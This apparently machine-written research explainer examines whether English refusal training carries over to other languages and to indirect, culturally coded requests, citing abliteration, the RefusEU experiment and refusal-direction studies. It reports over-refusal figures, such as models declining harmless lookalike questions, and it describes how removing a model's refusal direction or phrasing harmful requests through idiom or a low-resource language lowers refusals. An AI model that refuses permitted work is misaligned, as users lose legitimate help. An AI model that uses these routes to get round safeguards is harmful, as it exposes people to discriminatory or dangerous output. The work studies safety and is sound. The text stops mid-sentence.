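# Does Refusal Training in English Transfer to Culturally Embedded Indirection?

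## What are refusal training and culturally embedded indirection?

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. A base model, which has had only its initial training on huge amounts of text, continues whatever text it is given. Developers therefore train it further on examples of how an assistant should behave, including some in which the assistant declines a request. Most of these refusal examples are in English, and most state the request plainly.

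People often use indirection, which means saying something without stating it literally, such as through an idiom or a riddle. Indirection is culturally embedded when a listener needs knowledge common in a particular culture to decode it. In Chinese, for example, to "fry squid" is to fire someone. The question is whether a model trained to refuse plainly worded requests in English still refuses when the same requests are made in another language through culturally embedded indirection. No published study appears to vary language, form and cultural content together while also checking that the model understood, so the answer has to come from several related lines of research.

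In a mild example, an employer asks a model to write a letter dismissing an employee because she is pregnant. This is illegal in many countries, including China and the United Kingdom. The model should decline to write the letter, though it may well explain the law.

### Learning from example refusals

In the simplest kind of refusal training, developers pair a request with the reply they want, then adjust the model to make that reply more likely. For the dismissal letter, the reply would be a short apology and a sentence about discrimination.

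Models can learn to refuse harmful requests from surprisingly few examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned the base versions of four open models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, then complied with about 2% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets, but with 21% on average across four benchmarks with more varied or adversarial wording. It also became overcautious, properly answering only about 40% of harmless questions that share words with harmful ones. For example, it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

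Kim and Kim split each training refusal into its stock opening ("I'm sorry, but...") and the explanation after it. Training on the explanations alone raised proper answers to the harmless lookalikes to 71% and 60% on the two sets, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one set and rose to 6% on the other. In another experiment, they put the stock opening only on the fifty or so replies whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", answers to harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%. The effect was not limited to the chosen word, since answers to questions about money fell whichever word they chose. Still, the training partly taught the model to link particular English words to a stock reply, and indirection leaves those words out.

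### Learning from preference pairs

Developers can also show the model two replies to one request and train it to favour the better one. For *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a dataset of over 4,000 such pairs in each of 12 European languages. Each entry contains a harmful question, a "chosen" refusal and a "rejected" harmful answer. They got the refusals by instructing a large model to refuse, and the harmful answers from a copy of that model with its refusals disabled.

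The usual method for learning from such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. DPO makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Training minimises the following loss:

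$$\text{loss} = -\,\text{average}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_{\text{refusal}} - s_{\text{letter}})\big)\Big], \qquad s_y = \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the request and y a reply to it, either the refusal (preferred) or the letter. The model in training gives a reply probability p_new and the frozen copy gives it p_old, so the shift s is positive for a reply that training has made more likely and negative for one it has made less likely. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and the average runs over all the pairs. At the start the two models are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training then makes the refusal twice as likely and the letter half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626 with β at 0.1. Each update raises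 the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the letter, and as Rafailov and colleagues show, the update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

The loss covers only the requests in the training set. If every x is in plain English, nothing in the formula rewards refusing a request phrased as a Chinese idiom. Training changes how the model responds to such a request only because the same parameters process both kinds of input. Cross-lingual transfer (an effect of training in one language on behaviour in another) is therefore possible but not guaranteed.

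Some developers no longer train models simply to answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a score for the reply's safety by a score for its helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues criticize the older method for depending on the intent visible in the request. OpenAI's refusal-trained model o3 fully answered one wording of a question but refused outright when a more openly suspicious wording asked for the same information. Scoring the reply should help with indirection, since a discriminatory letter is discriminatory however the employer asked for it, but the model still has to recognize that the letter is discriminatory.

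### How little of the training is about safety, and how much of that is English

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few models whose full training recipe is public. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown in which three safety datasets supply about 110,000 of the model's 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, or 5%, and about 10% of its preference pairs. The multilingual examples are a separate collection, which also makes up about 5% of the fine-tuning data.

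The recipe works on ordinary safety tests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports an unsafe-answer rate of 39.0% for the 7-billion-parameter base model and 3.9% for the final assistant on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. DPO raised the rate after the example-based stage, and the reinforcement learning that followed did not bring it back down to its earlier level. This may be because nine in ten of the DPO pairs concern something other than safety, but the comparison cannot isolate a cause.

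Even a hundred thousand training examples can't cover every way of asking for something harmful in every language and idiom, so refusal training has to generalise, mostly from English. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 113 (78.5%) contain only English. Just six consist of good example conversations made for training. The proportion is nearly the same in research papers. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) counted safety papers at the main computational linguistics conferences and their workshops. In 2024, 118 of 153 (77%) dealt only with English, and over the five years from 2020 the figure was 169 of 218. Half of the English-only papers never name the language they studied. Yong and colleagues chose these venues because they expected them to be the most linguistically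 diverse, so the English-only share is probably higher elsewhere.

These counts cover public work, and companies' private training data may differ. Yong and colleagues checked the system reports of 24 top-ranked models. Twenty supported many languages, and five reported safety training and testing across languages.

Tests in other languages often begin as English ones. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) examined 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and found only eight that native speakers had written from scratch. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks centre on low-resource languages, meaning those with little text or few tools available for training models. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of the multilingual studies it reviewed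 only measure safety and do not try to train models to be safer. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 50 studies that translated English benchmarks represent culturally rooted harms poorly.

### The kinds of indirection

An idiom is a set phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words. A German who says "I understand only train station" (*ich verstehe nur Bahnhof*) has understood nothing. A euphemism softens or sidesteps a sensitive subject. A French employer who "thanks" a member of staff (*remercier*) may be firing them. Poh, Sammartino and colleagues (2026) collected euphemisms in seven languages for *The Multilingual Euphemism Benchmark*, and they stress that the same words can carry several senses. "Pull the plug" can mean ending a patient's life support, cancelling a project or unplugging a device, and only the context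 shows which is meant.

A proverb gives general advice or comment through a specific image. When an expert makes a mistake, for example, a Japanese speaker might console them by saying that even monkeys fall from trees. A riddle describes a thing and leaves the listener to name it. The answer to the Swahili riddle "My house has no door" is an egg. Literary forms such as allegory spread the hidden meaning over a whole work. In Attar's Persian poem *The Conference of the Birds*, a flock goes looking for its king, the Simorgh. Thirty birds survive the journey and discover that they themselves are the Simorgh, a pun that works only in Persian, where *si morgh* means "thirty birds". The poem is about the soul's search for God.

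A model can store an idiom much as it stores a long word, but it has to solve an unfamiliar riddle and keep track of an allegory over many lines. A finding about idioms may therefore be weak evidence about riddles.

Phrases are culturally embedded to different degrees. Many people could guess what "pull the plug" means. Yong and colleagues cite the use of "banana" in Southeast Asia to disparage people of Asian descent for adopting Western values (yellow outside, white inside), a meaning few outsiders would guess.

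### Language, form and cultural content

A request can change in its language, in its form (plain or indirect), or in its cultural content, meaning the customs, people and institutions it is about. Studies and headlines often run these together. The dismissal letter pulls them apart:

| Request | What differs from plain English |
|---|---|
| "Write a letter dismissing her because she is pregnant." | Nothing |
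| 写一封信，因为她怀孕而解雇她。 (the same, in plain Chinese) | Language |
| "Write a letter giving her the sack because she is pregnant." | Form |
| 写一封信炒她鱿鱼，因为她怀孕了。 (literally "fry her squid") | Language and form |
| "Write a letter dismissing her because she will be away for *zuo yuezi*." | Cultural content |

*Zuo yuezi* is the month of rest that many Chinese mothers keep after giving birth. The last request is in plain English, but a reader who has never heard of the custom will not see that it concerns maternity.

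If a model refuses the plain English request but writes the letter when asked with the Chinese squid idiom, that comparison alone cannot show whether the language or the idiom caused the failure. The plain Chinese and English idiom versions test each factor separately. If the model refuses both and fails only on the Chinese idiom, the cause is either the combination of the two factors or the model's grasp of that particular idiom. An experimenter could also use the literal translation, "fry her squid", in an English request, which would keep the language fixed while still requiring knowledge of the Chinese idiom.

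*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) comes closest to making this separation at scale. It turns harmful requests into templates with blanks, translates the templates, and fills the blanks with either general terms or local ones, such as organisations and events from the culture in question. Translated and localised requests share a template and a language, so a difference between them comes mostly from cultural content. The design does not set out to vary form, for example by turning a plain request into an idiom or a riddle.

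### What a refusal needs

For a model to refuse the squid letter for the right reason, it has to understand that the employer wants someone dismissed, recognise that dismissing her for being pregnant is wrong, and act on that by declining. Call these U, H and A. The chance that all of them happen is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{refusal}) = P(U) \times P(H \mid U) \times P(A \mid U, H)$$

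The middle term is the chance that the model recognises the harm, given that it has understood the request, and the last is the chance that it declines, given that it has done both. The table below gives an example with invented numbers. It assumes that a model writes a usable letter if it understands the request and does not refuse, and something irrelevant if it does not understand.

| Invented case | P(U) | P(H given U) | P(A given U, H) | Refuses | Writes the letter | Irrelevant reply |
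|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Chinese idiom, strong model | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| Chinese idiom, weak model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 17% | 13% | 70% |

The weak model refuses far less often than the strong one but also does far less harm, because it usually fails to understand what the employer wants. The risky case is a model that understands enough to help but does not recognise the harm. This case accounts for 32 of the 34 percentage points of harmful letters in the strong model's row (0.80 × 0.40). If comprehension improved while recognition stayed at 0.60, the model would write more harmful letters.

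Mustafa and Wu point out that models learn their languages during pretraining, on diverse text, while the safety training that follows is largely English. A model could therefore easily learn to understand "fry squid" without learning to refuse harmful requests that use it. The opposite expectation is also reasonable. If a model turns the idiom into the same internal idea of dismissal that the plain word produces, and recognizes harm from that idea, it should refuse without separate training on the idiom. Refusal of plainly worded requests does transfer between languages to some extent, and researchers can partly observe recognition through the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests. Much of the disagreement is about whether recognition depends on meaning or on surface words, and Kim and Kim's experiments suggest that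 it depends at least partly on surface words.

The formula doesn't account for refusals made for the wrong reason, which look like successes in the data. A model might decline because the word "pregnant" near "letter" resembles something in its training, without understanding the squid.

### What the studies count

Papers usually report an "attack success rate", which is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. This report calls it the harmful-answer rate. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse, whether or not its answer is useful. The two rates can differ widely. In the invented table, the weak model's compliance rate on the Chinese idiom is 83%, but its harmful-answer rate is 13%.

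Most of that gap is non-engagement, meaning irrelevant or incoherent replies that are harmless but are not refusals. For example, a model that answers the squid request with cooking tips for expectant mothers has not engaged. This matters most for languages in which models are already weak. Drawing on 207 studies, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues treat harmful answers and lost relevance as separate problems, and report that instruction-following falls by 20 percentage points in low-resource languages.

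Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, such as one for an actual fried squid recipe that a pregnant colleague asked for. Researchers measure it because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfect. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of the translated requests in one of Neuwinger and colleagues' test sets, but it refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts. The 31.8% figure may be too high, because human raters agreed that a "harmless" prompt was harmless only 65% of the time.

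Refusal rates from different papers are also hard to compare directly because the papers use different rules to judge answers. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani let two safety classifiers label each RefusEU answer and bring in a third model when they disagree, while Neuwinger and colleagues rely on a single model. Kim and Kim count a partial or overcautious answer to a harmless question as a failure, which a count of outright refusals would miss. Indirection makes judging harder still, because an automatic judge that does not recognize the idiom may mark a discriminatory letter as harmless, or a page of squid recipes as compliance.

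## Does refusal learned in English carry over to plain requests in other languages?

Most refusal learned in English carries over to plain requests in other languages, at least European ones, but models still tend to give more harmful answers in languages they handle less well. The first studies focused on what failed to carry over. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on harmful questions from users who were not trying to evade safeguards. Fewer than 1% of the English answers were unsafe, but speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely as speakers of major languages to come across harmful content. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that all four models it tested were much less safe outside English, with the worst results in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. A 2026 study of 12 Indian languages, cited by Lemofouet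 and colleagues, still found that models became steadily less safe as a language's resources decreased.

*The Language Barrier* (2024) found that answers to harmful requests were less often relevant in lower-resource languages. A low rate of harmful answers in a language the model handles poorly may therefore partly reflect answers that don't engage with the request.

Results were more hopeful for toxicity, meaning insulting or hateful text. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) applied DPO with English pairs only and then tested the models in 17 languages. The chance of a toxic output from mGPT, a multilingual base model, fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also improved, although little of their initial training text was in languages other than English. The size of the effect varied by language. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for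 Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025), which studied a different training method, found larger reductions in Indo-European languages than in others, and better results in Spanish and German than in languages with different scripts.

Avoiding toxicity is easier than refusing, though. In these tests the model continues a piece of text, and it succeeds by staying polite.

### The RefusEU experiment

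Krasnodębska and colleagues tested refusal directly by training the same models to refuse in different sets of languages. They started from versions of Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B) that other developers had "abliterated", meaning they had found each model's refusal direction and removed it from the computation. An abliterated model can still answer questions but seldom refuses. These models gave harmful answers to 59% (8B) and 68% (70B) of the test requests, compared with 10% and 3% for Meta's original models.

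The researchers then retrained each abliterated model with DPO in four runs. The first used 2,889 pairs in English. The second used the same number in each of six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese). The third, "balanced" run added Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, and the last used all of these languages except English. The paper calls the six added languages low-resource, but they are low-resource only compared with languages like French, and most of the world's languages have far less text online.

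The test set has 1,400 harmful requests in each language, 100 for each of 14 categories such as non-violent crime and invasion of privacy. The table gives the harmful-answer rate, averaged over each group of six languages.

| Training | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original model | – | 2.02% | 18.49% | 1.61% | 4.42% |
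| Abliterated, before retraining | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All 12 languages (balanced) | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |
| All but English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |

In the 70B model, refusal learned in English did not fully carry over to lower-resource languages. After English-only training, the model still gave harmful answers to 9.06% of requests in these languages, about twelve times the 0.77% rate after balanced training. The gap appears in all six languages, but its size varies widely. After English-only training, the rate of harmful answers was 2.1% in Polish and 19.8% in Slovenian. It was 3.2% in Czech but 13.5% in Slovak, even though Czechs and Slovaks can largely understand each other.

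Still, most of the refusal transferred. Training on English pairs alone eliminated 87% of the 70B model's harmful answers in six languages absent from the training set. Refusal also transferred to English. After training on the 11 other languages, the model gave harmful answers to 2.4% of English requests, down from 81%.

With the 8B model, however, balanced training did worst of the four runs. Over all 12 languages, 3.52% of answers were still harmful after balanced training, compared with 2.52% after English-only training and 2.13% after training without English, which did best. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced training gave the lowest rates for both models, but this doesn't match their own figures for the 8B model. On two existing toxicity tests, the 8B model also did no better after balanced training (2.23% and 3.04% harmful answers) than after English-only training (0.99%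 and 3.03%).

The order of the 8B runs may not mean much, because their averages all lie within a point and a half of each other. Single runs can apparently differ by more than that for reasons unrelated to the choice of languages. When the 70B model was trained on everything but English, it gave harmful answers to 8.25% of Polish requests, about four times its rate after English-only training, even though the training set included Polish. The 70B model's gap is larger than the 8B differences and is in the same direction in six languages, so it is harder to dismiss.

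### Training on one language at a time

The researchers also retrained the 8B model on each of the other 11 languages alone. The table shows some of the harmful-answer rates, with training languages on the left and test languages along the top. The last column is the average over all 11 languages the model did not train on, including those not shown.

| Trained on | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Latvian | Average of the 11 others |
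|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94% | 0.43% | 0.36% | 2.04% | 2.41% | 6.16% | 2.7% |
| French | 1.14% | 1.14% | 0.79% | 2.26% | 1.85% | 7.30% | 3.7% |
| German | 3.93% | 3.36% | 2.64% | 2.89% | 2.61% | 16.32% | 6.2% |
| Spanish | 6.61% | 0.79% | 1.93% | 6.03% | 7.60% | 23.75% | 8.9% |
| Portuguese | 5.29% | 2.07% | 4.86% | 6.41% | 7.81% | 26.07% | 12.1% |
| Polish | 12.00% | 4.71% | 5.29% | 3.43% | 5.60% | 19.64% | 8.6% |
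| Czech | 10.50% | 5.14% | 5.36% | 3.88% | 1.24% | 18.82% | 8.9% |
| Latvian | 35.00% | 26.07% | 22.07% | 33.00% | 23.89% | 8.07% | 22.0% |

A language model wrote the requests separately in each language, so the Latvian requests are not translations of the English ones and may be easier or harder. Comparisons within a column are therefore safer than comparisons across a row, because every result in a column comes from the same requests.

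Refusal training does not transfer equally in both directions. After training in English, 6% of answers in Latvian were harmful, compared with 35% of answers in English after training in Latvian. For seven of the 11 other languages, including Latvian and Portuguese, training in English worked better than training in the test language. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that training in English alone is insufficient, which is based mainly on the 70B model.

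The asymmetry may arise because the model knows English and French much better than Latvian, so what it learns from them is less tied to particular words, though the experiment doesn't test this directly. Poor Latvian training data is a less likely explanation. When a researcher checked 100 training pairs in each language, the "rejected" answer, which is supposed to be harmful, was actually dangerous in 93 of the English pairs but only 63 of the Latvian ones. The French pairs also scored 63, yet French was the second-best language to train on.

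Refusal training in one language seems to help in related languages. Training on Spanish left 1.9% of answers in Portuguese harmful, and training on Portuguese left 2.1% in Spanish. Krasnodębska and colleagues also cite Polish and Czech as an example, but training on French or German reduced harmful answers in Czech more than training on Polish did. The results for Lithuanian and Latvian, each other's closest living relatives, are mixed. Training on Lithuanian cut harmful answers in Latvian from 54% to 14%, the third-best result from another language, behind English and French. Training on Latvian cut them in Lithuanian from 42% to 18%, but every other language except Portuguese did at least as well.

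### Replies in the wrong language

Some of the 8B model's good results came when it mostly failed to reply in the language of the request. After training on French alone, it replied to Czech requests in Czech only 13% of the time, and after German alone only 8%. After Italian alone, it replied in Czech 92% of the time, but 7.6% of its answers to Czech requests were harmful, compared with 1.9% after French. After English alone, it replied to Slovak requests in Slovak 23% of the time and to Czech requests in Czech 41% of the time.

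The replies in the wrong language were presumably mostly in English, in which the model has had the most practice refusing. If so, the model may have refused Slovak requests more by switching to English than by learning to refuse in Slovak. In the six high-resource languages, the four main 8B runs fit this explanation. The share of replies in the right language ranged from 92% for high-resource training down to 67% for balanced training, and the harmful-answer rate fell in the same order. The results in lower-resource languages fit less well. The balanced run and the run without English both replied in the right language about 70% of the time, but the balanced run gave twice as many harmful answers.

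Across all 12 languages, the balanced model used the right language only about 68% of the time, the same as the English-only model, so the problem was not unique to English-only training. In French, the balanced model did so just 22% of the time.

GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to about 1% of the same requests, and it almost always refused with one stock sentence in English. A refusal in English is unhelpful to a Slovak speaker who can't read it, but it is not dangerous.

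Some of the 8B model's apparent safety after English-only training may be an inability to answer. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the models ordinary tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and had another model score the results for correctness from 1 to 5. In the lower-resource languages, the 8B model averaged 2.05 before retraining and 1.14 after English-only training. Replies in the wrong language may account for part of the drop, and scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed. Even so, a model that cannot write a polite request in Latvian is unlikely to give much help with fraud in that language. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly criticises safety tests with free-form answers for often confusing unsafe behaviour with basic grammatical failure.

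The 70B model avoids most of these problems. It almost always replied in the right language after all four kinds of training, and its correctness score in the lower-resource languages only fell from 4.15 to 3.48 after English-only training. Its 9.06% is therefore better evidence about transfer than the 8B model's 3.29%.

### More data, or more languages?

Even for the 70B model, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the balanced set contained 12 times as many pairs as the English one. Each run made three passes through its data, so the model also saw 12 times as many examples in training. The researchers could have isolated the effect of language by spreading 2,889 pairs over the 12 languages, about 240 in each, or by training on 34,668 pairs in English, but they did neither.

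The high-resource run used six times as much data as the English run, but harmful answers in the lower-resource languages fell only from 9.06% to 5.18%. Adding the lower-resource languages doubled the data and brought the rate down to 0.77%. The amount of data is therefore probably not the whole explanation, and examples in the target language seem to help.

A second problem is that Meta had already trained the original models to refuse, and the original 70B model did so fairly well in all 12 languages. Abliteration may have left most of that training in place and only cut the link between recognising harm and declining. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) proposes that models use much the same refusal direction in every language. If so, a few thousand English pairs could restore the link in all of them at once. Retraining would then repair only the last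 factor in the formula for refusal, the chance that a model declines once it has recognised the harm. A base model would also have to learn to recognise harm, and that might not carry over from English examples so easily.

The toxicity work is some evidence against this explanation, because mGPT was a base model with no earlier safety training to revive. The 8B model also ended up with fewer harmful answers in the lower-resource languages than Meta's original, which is further evidence against it, although the model's wrong-language replies make that result hard to trust. An experiment that started from a base model would settle the question. Starting both sizes from the same recipe would also help, because the two abliterated models were separate releases and may differ in more than size.

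### Models as their developers release them

Among the unmodified open models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, size made a large difference. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave harmful answers to about 17% of requests in the lower-resource languages, compared with about 4% for the 14-billion-parameter version. But a model with a small gap between languages can still be unsafe. Mistral Nemo gave harmful answers to 38% of requests in English and was about as bad in the lower-resource languages.

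Developers of the strongest models rarely publish safety results by language. One exception is Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, which covers three models in seven languages. Each cell in the table below gives the harmful-answer rate, followed by the over-refusal rate. The harmful-answer rate is 100% minus the share of harmful requests that Anthropic reports received a harmless response.

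| Language | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.63% / 0.39% | 2.00% / 0.25% | 2.36% / 0.03% |
| French | 0.84% / 0.61% | 1.71% / 0.24% | 2.22% / 0.04% |
| Russian | 0.80% / 0.40% | 1.96% / 0.27% | 2.03% / 0.05% |
| Chinese | 0.64% / 0.57% | 1.64% / 0.37% | 2.47% / 0.08% |
| Korean | 0.49% / 0.81% | 1.22% / 0.43% | 1.99% / 0.08% |
| Hindi | 0.41% / 1.11% | 0.68% / 0.83% | 1.94% / 0.06% |
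| Arabic | 0.29% / 1.09% | 1.07% / 0.49% | 2.10% / 0.05% |

The old pattern has reversed. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gave harmful answers most often in English and did far better in Hindi, one of the three worst languages in the 2023 tests. They aren't necessarily better at recognising harm in Hindi. Opus 4.6 seems to be generally more cautious in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, where it gave the fewest harmful answers but also refused harmless requests most often. The differences between languages are small, though, and almost vanish for Mythos Preview.

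All seven are major languages, so these results are little guide to how Claude would do in Slovenian, let alone in a language with almost no written text. Later figures are less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the main results for the same seven languages only as a combined figure. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the model failed to give a harmless response to 5.33% of harmful requests. On Anthropic's website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the rate was 0.47%. If each language had an equal share of the test, 5.33% overall could mean about 5% in every language, or none in six languages and 37% in the seventh. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents its main benchmarks by type of harm.

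A model's caution can differ even between two well-resourced languages. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on harmless requests that sound harmful, with and without an opening that referred to a supreme court. The opening made Llama 3.1 8B refuse much more often in both French and German. On sexual topics, for example, its refusal rate rose from 9% to 56% in French and from 6% to 59% in German. For Apertus, an open Swiss model, the opening increased refusals sharply in French but much less in German. The researchers checked its German replies by hand and confirmed that it had answered the requests.

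For many languages, researchers would first need a reliable way to count refusals. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested an existing multilingual refusal detector with no training in African languages. It scored below 70 on F1, a scale up to 100 that penalises both missed refusals and false alarms. A new detector with African-language training data scored above 90. Researchers who relied on the older detector could easily mistake its errors for a difference between languages.

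### Plain requests only

RefusEU provides little evidence about indirection because its requests were written by a model instructed to ask a direct question. The same two safety classifiers that helped select the requests also grade the answers, so any kind of harm that both miss would be absent from the test and the results.

The requests come in ten styles, including youth slang, local dialect and song lyrics, any of which could bring in an idiom. But the writing model was allowed to ignore the style where it didn't suit the crime, and the reviewer found the intended style in only 61 of 100 Polish examples and 88 of 100 Latvian ones. The reviewer also worked from machine translations, which often lose idioms. The researchers translated the style descriptions from Polish into the other languages, and no description calls for a proverb, riddle or euphemism from the local culture. The paper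 doesn't report harmful-answer rates by style, so even the effect of slang is unknown. The experiment therefore covers plain requests in other languages, but not indirect ones like the fried squid in the dismissal letter example.

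## Do models use the same internal signal to refuse in every language?

Models seem to use much the same internal signal to refuse in every language where they already refuse well. In languages with little training text, the signal is weaker, and in a few of them researchers can barely find it. If the signal responds to meaning, it could work for idioms too.

### Concepts shared between languages

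A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Researchers compare activations to see whether the same idea produces similar ones in two languages.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) examined whether Llama models use English as an intermediate step when they process other languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe its conclusion as a middle position, in which the representations are multilingual but align best with English.

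Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They approximated its activity with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable idea, and asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the computation they judged multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question used. To get this result, they had to apply the new features at six times their natural strength.

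Languages share the most features in a model's middle layers. The first and last layers, which process input words and produce output words, are much more language-specific. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. English still has a special role, since the shared features for "large" connect more strongly to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages. But English-heavy training doesn't fully explain the sharing, because *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared representations even in models trained without English or any other dominant language.

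These examples are to some extent selected successes, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. "Small" is also an easy concept, and a model could represent it the same way across languages without doing so for the judgement that a request is harmful.

### How to read the refusal direction

As a formula, the refusal direction is:

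$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\mathbf{h}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

Here H is a set of harmful requests, N a set of harmless ones and **h**(x) the list of activations at one layer, near the end of request x. The result is an arrow from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. The projection of a request onto this arrow gives a score for how far along it the request lies:

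$$s(x) = \mathbf{h}(x) \cdot \frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}$$

Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but this invented example uses two. Suppose that harmless English requests average (2, 2) and harmful ones average (6, 5). The arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the score is 0.8 times the first activation plus 0.6 times the second. The average harmless request scores 2.8 and the average harmful one scores 7.8. Suppose also that the model refuses any request that scores above 5.3, halfway between these averages.

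| Invented request | Activations | Score | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal letter, plain English | (6, 4) | 7.2 | Yes |
| Dismissal letter, plain Chinese | (3, 8) | 7.2 | Yes |
| Dismissal letter, "fry her squid" in Chinese | (1, 6) | 4.4 | No |
| Fried squid recipe, in Chinese | (0, 4) | 2.4 | No |

The plain Chinese letter lies far from the English one but has the same score, because changing the language moved it at right angles to the arrow. The idiom version scores higher than the recipe, so the model picked up something from the idiom, but not enough to make it refuse. The score alone doesn't show whether the model interpreted the idiom only partly, or interpreted it fully but represented the request as only slightly harmful.

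Researchers compare the arrows of two languages by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine ignores length, so two languages can share a refusal direction even if the model refuses reliably in only one of them. For example, an arrow of (1.6, 1.2) in another language would point the same way as (4, 3), but the average harmful request would score only 2 points above the average harmless one instead of 5. If harmless requests in that language still averaged 2.8, harmful ones would average 4.8, and the model would answer many of them.

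The direction also does more than correlate with refusal, as the abliterated models in the RefusEU experiment show.

### Fourteen languages

For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse, a set of English test requests with machine translations into 13 other languages. They gave three models 572 harmful requests in each language. The table shows some of the compliance rates.

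| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 21.0% | 14.9% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Yoruba, a West African language, is an outlier in every model. Among the other languages, the amount of training text is a poor predictor of how well a model does. Llama, for example, did worse in Japanese and Korean than in Thai.

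The refusal directions of the different languages were nearly parallel, and a direction computed in English, German, Chinese or Thai also controlled refusal in the other languages. For example, strengthening the English direction in Gemma reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but in Yoruba it fell from 58% to 28%.

Before computing each language's refusal direction, Wang and colleagues dropped the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, which favours finding near-parallel directions. The result therefore describes only requests that the model already tended to refuse, and these may be few in a language like Yoruba.

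If the direction is shared, why do models comply more outside English? Wang and colleagues point to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, which they measured with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance from requests in its own group and b its average distance from the other group:

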